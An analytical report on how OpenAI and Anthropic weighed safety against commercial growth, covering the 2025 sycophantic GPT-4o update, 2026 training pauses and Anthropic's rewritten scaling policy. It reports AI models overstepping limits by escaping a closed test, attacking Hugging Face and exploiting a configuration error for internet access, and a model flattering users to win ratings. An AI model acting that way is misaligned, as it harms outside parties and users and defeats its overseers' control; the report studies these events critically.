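In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work, whereas Microsoft did not reserve a fixed share of its resources for security in either of its security orders. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers who are short of it cannot run large experiments.

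### A fifth of the chips

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20%. The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

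According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. If it meant a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, for all four years, the team should have had 20 of every 100 chips from the start. If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%, the team should have started with five. The source also mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth, so OpenAI could have left at least 14 of the 20 percentage points until the last year.

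The Superalignment team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That share fits only the most lenient reading of the promise. OpenAI could argue that in May 2024 it still had three years to deliver the rest, but it dissolved the team that month.

The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then rehired him. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier, in which case the board dispute cannot fully explain it. Chips were also scarce, and Kahn's sources did not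 say which projects got those Superalignment had requested, so their accounts do not establish that ChatGPT's growth was the reason.

When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for quite some time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. In the same posts, he told employees that he was counting on them to "ship" a change of culture, Goldman (2024) reported. Leike is a better witness than most departing critics because he had run the team and spoke under his own name, but he did not name a specific decision in which OpenAI had put a product ahead of safety.

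Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. Scientists disagree about this, and the position is reasonable because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist. But staff who test the next model work to its launch schedule, whereas no launch depended on Superalignment's research.

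OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. Researchers leave for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence about safety. The public record may also contain too little criticism, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who spoke against it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it.

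Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety tests. OpenAI also released two products that year, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, before publishing their safety reports, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. The brief presents these events as background to the failed ChatGPT update in April, but OpenAI's account of that failure points to a different problem.

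### The update of April 2025

In early 2023, a few months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track the chatbot's use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial and that some colleagues asked why usage would matter. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with Turley and more than 40 other current and former employees. The investigation reported that by April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

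That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive acts.

The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model a prompt, score its answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had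 weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on the weight given to the ratings:

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
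|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If one team raises the weight from 0% to 20%, candor is still the better strategy, and testing that change will reveal no problem. A second increase of the same size brings the weight to 40%, past the one-third point at which flattery becomes the better strategy. Nobody would notice unless they tested the two changes together for this particular fault.

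OpenAI tested the combined version for ability and safety, but it had no test for sycophancy and no rule for blocking a launch over it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception were used mainly to track progress.

Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The last check was a hands-on trial, known inside the company as a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user.

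OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried the model liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The company's argument was reasonable at the time, because its testers could not measure what bothered them, and a firm that stopped every release that felt wrong to someone would also stop many good ones. Managers could have believed that they were siding with users against a few specialists, much as Goodrow did at YouTube when he argued that people who watch longer are happier. But the testers were there to catch problems that the measurements missed, and their judgement can never change a decision if a good A/B result always overrides it.

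The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts are compatible if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but then OpenAI's version makes the warning sound vaguer than it was. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, some staff had warned earlier that relying too heavily on users' preferences could make a model unsafe.

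### How far OpenAI rolled the update back

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once and posted examples, including one in which the chatbot said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

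OpenAI reversed the update quickly, and doing so was easy because it still had the old model. The decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI ranks safety against growth, since its most vocal users hated the update and keeping it might have driven people away.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus accepted some sycophancy to keep a more capable product, within days of the failure.

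On 2 May OpenAI announced that it would now treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release. It promised to act on testers' judgement or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. On paper, this extended the veto to the kind of case OpenAI had just mishandled. But the new rule applied only to launches, and hundreds of millions of people were already using GG.

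The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so blocking it would probably have prevented few of these cases. Replacing GG sooner might have prevented more. OpenAI and others say it is uncertain how much chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, a product team that measures success by whether users return each day will count some very troubled users as successes.

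OpenAI did not have the figures that could have shown this. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun to search conversations for distress. After August 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the usual rate was similar in April, the rule of thumb used earlier for YouTube's tests suggests that detecting a doubling would have taken about 34,000 users in each group, and detecting a 10% rise about 2.4 million. A moderately large A/B test could therefore have detected a severe effect if OpenAI had been measuring these signs.

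OpenAI put more people on the problem. In the spring it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more resources to understanding it, according to the *Journal* report on Low's blog. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, agreed with users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

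Altman restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o because many users complained about GPT-5's colder tone, even though OpenAI had replaced the older model partly for safety reasons. The decision is hard to classify as simply choosing growth over safety. Some of those users described GPT-4o as a friend, and losing it abruptly could have hurt them too. OpenAI also kept GPT-5 as the default, accepting some unpopularity in return for a safer product.

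### From code orange to code red

In October 2025 Turley declared another code orange, this time for growth. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the *Journal* separately reported a code orange that month about ChatGPT's growth.

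A 5% rise equals about 24 successive gains of 0.2%, the size YouTube's engineers used to look for, and the teams had less than three months to achieve it. Engineers given such a target will look first for whatever produced a large gain before. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that training on users' preferences had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

In his message, as reported, Turley also attributed the slow growth partly to the safety improvements, though that doesn't mean he wanted to remove them. A model can in principle handle delusions better without sounding colder, and that month OpenAI also released a change that it said cut inadequate responses to mental health issues by 65%. Altman wrote in mid-October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he announced a choice of friendlier personalities and, for verified adults,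 erotic conversations. His confidence was premature, because the October figures came from the company's own tests and the *Times* reported that the model still sometimes responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Altman issued the code red on 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch led Google to do the same. Google had released Gemini 3 in November to great praise, and its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, according to Fortune (2025). Visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.8 billion in November. ChatGPT was still far ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users and over four times as many website visits as Gemini. But OpenAI had never made a profit and had signed contracts for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which it could pay for only if it kept growing quickly.

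Altman's memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, one person told Bloomberg in *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personal. AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* lists the work he delayed: advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant. He also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, a video generator, for eight weeks. The code red would end after OpenAI released another model in January. Nolan (2025) reported in *Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" and said many businesses did the same from time to time.

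None of these reports shows Altman taking people or computing power from safety work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* mentions temporary transfers between teams but does not name the teams, so some of those employees may have worked on safety. The named projects were all commercial products. Delaying some of them may have temporarily reduced risk, since an agent that gives health advice and a chatbot that sells advertising can both cause harm.

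The order's top priority, which Altman described as "better use of user signals", affected safety more directly. He gave the example of coming first on LM Arena, a website where visitors pick which of two chatbots' answers they prefer. GPT-4o had done very well there, so Altman was asking staff to rely more on the kind of evidence that had misled the company in April. He also wanted more personalisation, in which the chatbot draws on facts about the user and past conversations. Some doctors suspected that this had made a few users' crises worse.

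OpenAI answered that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. It had also changed its training so that feedback could not have too much influence. These are the right precautions, since ratings contain useful information, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The danger depends on how much weight a company gives ratings and what it does when experts object.

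That month, some OpenAI employees asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, which was due within days of the memo, but executives kept the date, according to people familiar with the matter. The reports describe a dispute about quality and do not mention an unresolved safety problem. The dispute resembles Google employees' complaints that Bard was useless more than their warnings about its landing instructions. It shows that the code red made it harder for employees to get the release delayed, but not that OpenAI broke the launch rule it had adopted in May.

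### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released, escaped from a closed test and reached the open internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test.

OpenAI's response differed from its orders of the previous autumn. Early in August it paused some testing of Astra, an unreleased model, after internal results showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On 18 August it also paused some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning and that OpenAI was rewriting its safety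 rules. The company moved resources towards safety at the same time, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

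OpenAI paused partly to fix weaknesses that had already harmed another company and partly as a precaution. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model that reaches the Critical level needs strong safeguards while still in development, even if the company has no plan to release it. OpenAI slowed down when the evidence was only preliminary, which is how a veto rule should work. However, the evidence arrived within weeks of a public embarrassment, so nobody can tell whether the company would have been as strict without that embarrassment.

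A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. This time the company's own monitoring software had caught the problem, a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had promised tighter network controls in August, so the error suggests that the first repair was incomplete. But the company stopped work for 11 days over an incident with no reported victim, a lower threshold for action than it had applied to HH, which it withdrew only after a public outcry.

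OpenAI's strongest example of putting safety ahead of growth is its reported delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and some other models, which the company says did not yet meet its safety standards. A delayed model cannot attract customers, and a rival may release its own first. Pausing research hurts growth less in the short run, because people can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. The evidence for the delay comes from OpenAI, and the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* does not give its length, so outsiders cannot judge how much growth the company gave up.

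These decisions also differ from the code red in what the company was trying to protect. An escaped model that attacks strangers can bring lawsuits, new laws and a loss of trust, all of which threaten growth, so stopping to prevent another attack may serve the business as well as the public. Growth and safety conflict more over a fault like sycophancy, which users may enjoy and which makes them come back.

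### Reviews between stages

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, used by engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. But it described full safety cases as a "north star" to work towards, reasoning that each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

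A safety case requires the team that wants to launch a model to first show that the risk is acceptable, so missing evidence counts against the launch. In April 2025, HH launched because the uneasy testers could not prove that it was harmful. With a safety case, the team would have had to explain why a model that users loved and experts distrusted was safe, and thumbs-up ratings would not have shown that.

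By November OpenAI had turned part of this into a procedure, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before employees may use a model that has access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, examines alerts from employee use and brings in outside testers.

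The added review before internal use addresses a weakness, because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and happened before any launch meeting for it. Google had also planned to release Gemini 4 Argon in stages, but OpenAI's review starts earlier, while the model is still confined to research. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence delays its releases, but says it gains confidence in return.

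Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If the new reviews work the same way, OpenAI's leadership could overrule a failed review, as senior executives at Microsoft could with the final security review it introduced in 2004. There is a case for giving someone that power, since reviewers can be wrong. But Altman would then be one of the people deciding whether a safety objection should delay a product he had told the company to hurry.

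The framework also covers only some dangers. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI stopped checking for mass manipulation under the framework ten days before it released HH. In May 2025, the company promised to cover personality faults through its ordinary launch review instead. The 2026 rules are much more detailed on escape and cyberattacks, which is understandable after that summer, but they are less relevant to a chatbot whose only fault is agreeing with a vulnerable person for eight hours a day.

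### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned shortly after the second pause. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that he told NPR the "culture is broken".

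Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's method, writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a phrase also quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI calls this method iterative deployment. It releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's report of the essay. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

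OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The public record supports this, but the reply does not really answer him, because a company that works by trial and error also strengthens its safeguards after each failure. OpenAI introduced its new launch rule in 2025 after the sycophantic update, and tightened its controls in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack.

His job let him see many launches, but he wrote reports on them and didn't make the decisions. The quoted passages don't describe a particular warning that an executive rejected, and they don't show how much weight he gave to the August and September pauses. Those pauses are the best evidence against his charge, because OpenAI stopped training, which its future products depend on.

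OpenAI had written in its account of HH that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. This defence of learning from use was partly right for sycophancy, because the fault became obvious within two days of the full release and OpenAI could restore the old model within one more day. The defence is much weaker for a model that can break into other organisations' computers, because withdrawing the model does not undo an attack, and the victims may never have agreed to use the model.

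Robinson and OpenAI are closer on the remedy than the resignation suggests. OpenAI named nuclear power and aviation as the standard for safety cases and admitted that it could not yet meet that standard. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. OpenAI continues to train and release models under rules it improves as it learns, while Robinson thinks the present level of care is already too low for what the models can do. On 18 November, the day OpenAI published its new procedure, California announced that it had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which OpenAI's executives could not then drop to meet a launch date.

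## Anthropic and the pressure of competitors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021, and its leaders say the company's purpose is safety. In September 2023 they adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to stop even if other developers continued.

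### The policy before and after February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready. As a last resort, the company would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

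A footnote to this veto rule made an exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the existing danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic based its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on the reasoning in that footnote. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the entire industry, of which it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include a public safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

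Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not yet met that standard. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The company also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

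Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited the research institute RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

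Impossibility is the strongest of these reasons, since a firm that promises something it cannot do must eventually stop for good or break its promise. Ambiguity is less persuasive, because the old policy already addressed it by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic said it had followed this precautionary approach without undue burden.

The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company rewrote the rule as its models approached the levels at which following it might become burdensome. Anthropic defended the timing, saying it preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those levels.

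Readers of the new text asked whether Anthropic could still pause. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could. In the July version, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise applied. Any company is free to pause, so these additions state an intention but do not restore the commitment.

### Why a firm that wants to slow down may continue

Suppose two AI developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it equally if they move at the same pace, but a firm that continues while its rival slows down takes $80 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out the whole market. The chance of one is 5% if both firms slow down, 20% if only one does and 30% if neither does. Multiplying each firm's share by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives these expected values, in billions of dollars:

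| | Firm B slows down | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows down | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 16, B 64 |
| Firm A continues | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

A does better by continuing whether B slows down (64 instead of 47.5) or continues (35 instead of 16). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 35 each, although both would prefer to slow down together.

Leaders who care about safety for its own sake face a different problem. Suppose both firms' leaders count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else as a further loss of $150 billion. Slowing down together is then worth $40 billion to each firm, and continuing alone is worth only $34 billion, so neither wants to break a joint slowdown. But a firm that slows down alone expects to lose $14 billion, compared with $10 billion if both continue. Each firm will therefore slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same.

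Anthropic's reasoning in February resembles this second case, but the company also argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In the example, one firm's pause still cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. For Anthropic's argument to hold, the risk would have to rise when the careful firm stops, perhaps because the remaining firm has weaker safeguards and faces no pressure to improve them. But a pause might also lead other firms to slow down, since a strong rival can make them hurry, as when ChatGPT prompted Google to declare its code red.

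### The race model and the number of competitors

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) extended this kind of reasoning to any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.8 would have a 20% chance of causing one.

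The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. At 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would do so because it would be no worse off for trying. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.2, since the second team then cannot win even with no precautions. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4.

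More competitors usually mean a smaller gap between the best two teams, and therefore less safety. The model's equations give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Maximum skill | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own skill | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Every team's skill | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | Its own skill | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Every team's skill | 10% | 22% |

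Adding teams raises the danger in every row but the third. In that row, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and no team knows how close the others are. With five teams, the best one is nearly always skilled enough to take every precaution and still expect to win. The last two rows also illustrate the paper's most surprising result, that information can be dangerous, because teams that learn they are almost level take fewer precautions to get ahead.

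Real firms differ from the teams in the model. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas AI developers keep releasing new systems and sell them side by side, so a firm that falls behind can recover. Some precautions also help sales, because customers want reliable products. The teams choose their level of safety once, but real firms can change course after an accident, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. The model also leaves out a government that could punish a reckless team.

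In the model, one team's precautions never make another team more careful, and this is the difference that matters most to Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If precautions spread like this, the model is too pessimistic.

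The model fits Anthropic well in another respect. In the model, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

### What METR found inside Anthropic

A company whose models help build their successors can pull ahead quickly, or fear that a rival is about to. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined how much Anthropic's models were contributing to this work. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

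METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

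METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If it is right, then without AI, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR believed that other causes also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, because describing what speeds up research would help a rival do the same. But it also means that competition gives Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence the public would need to judge whether that competition is safe.

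METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

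The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It mattered because Anthropic's policy treated a model as highly capable at the point of doubling, and the public version left out the company's own doubt about whether it had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model.

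In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed, without being forced to by any outsider, that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In February it had named such filters as a success of its old policy, so the written safeguard was less complete in practice than it looked. However, the public learned of the gap because the new policy requires Anthropic to report changes and lapses in its safeguards.

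### Crossing the threshold

In the July version of its policy, Anthropic defined the threshold for automated AI research partly by results. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November assessment with this definition and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

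Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This admission is narrower than Cotra's reading, although the policy treats both grounds alike.

Under the current policy, crossing the threshold means that an outside expert must review any heavily redacted risk report, but Anthropic does not have to stop development. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of its AI development, search them for signs of misbehaviour by people or AI systems, and run ambitious research on security.

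The May 2025 policy was stricter. It required at least enough security to prevent theft by state-level attackers for any model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, and Anthropic had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. That promise would probably have faced its hardest test nine months after the company withdrew it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how the test would have ended, because the two thresholds are worded differently, the company's security may be better than the public knows, and the footnote about careless rivals offered a way out.

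Anthropic made the filing as part of preparing to sell shares to the public. In the October version, according to the news site Infobae, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer's daily code output was over 45 times the 2024 level. Investors may read these numbers as evidence of efficiency, while a safety evaluator will read them as a sign that automation is advancing. The numbers exaggerate the change, since METR estimated the gain in progress at about twofold.

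### Who can hold Anthropic to its policy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. They must tell their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. This check is useful because competition makes that argument tempting.

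The Trust has less power over the policy itself. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, so under these rules the Trust could have objected to the February rewrite but not blocked it. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer.

Reviewers have also gained some independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

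Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use contracts that discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. But it has narrowed access to its full risk reports. In February it said that all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted text. In July it changed this to guarantee the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted copy.

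### Influence from the front

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the resignation in its newsletter *AISN #81* and reported that public attention to AI risk had surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. The two apparently disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's conduct was an acceptable response to the danger.

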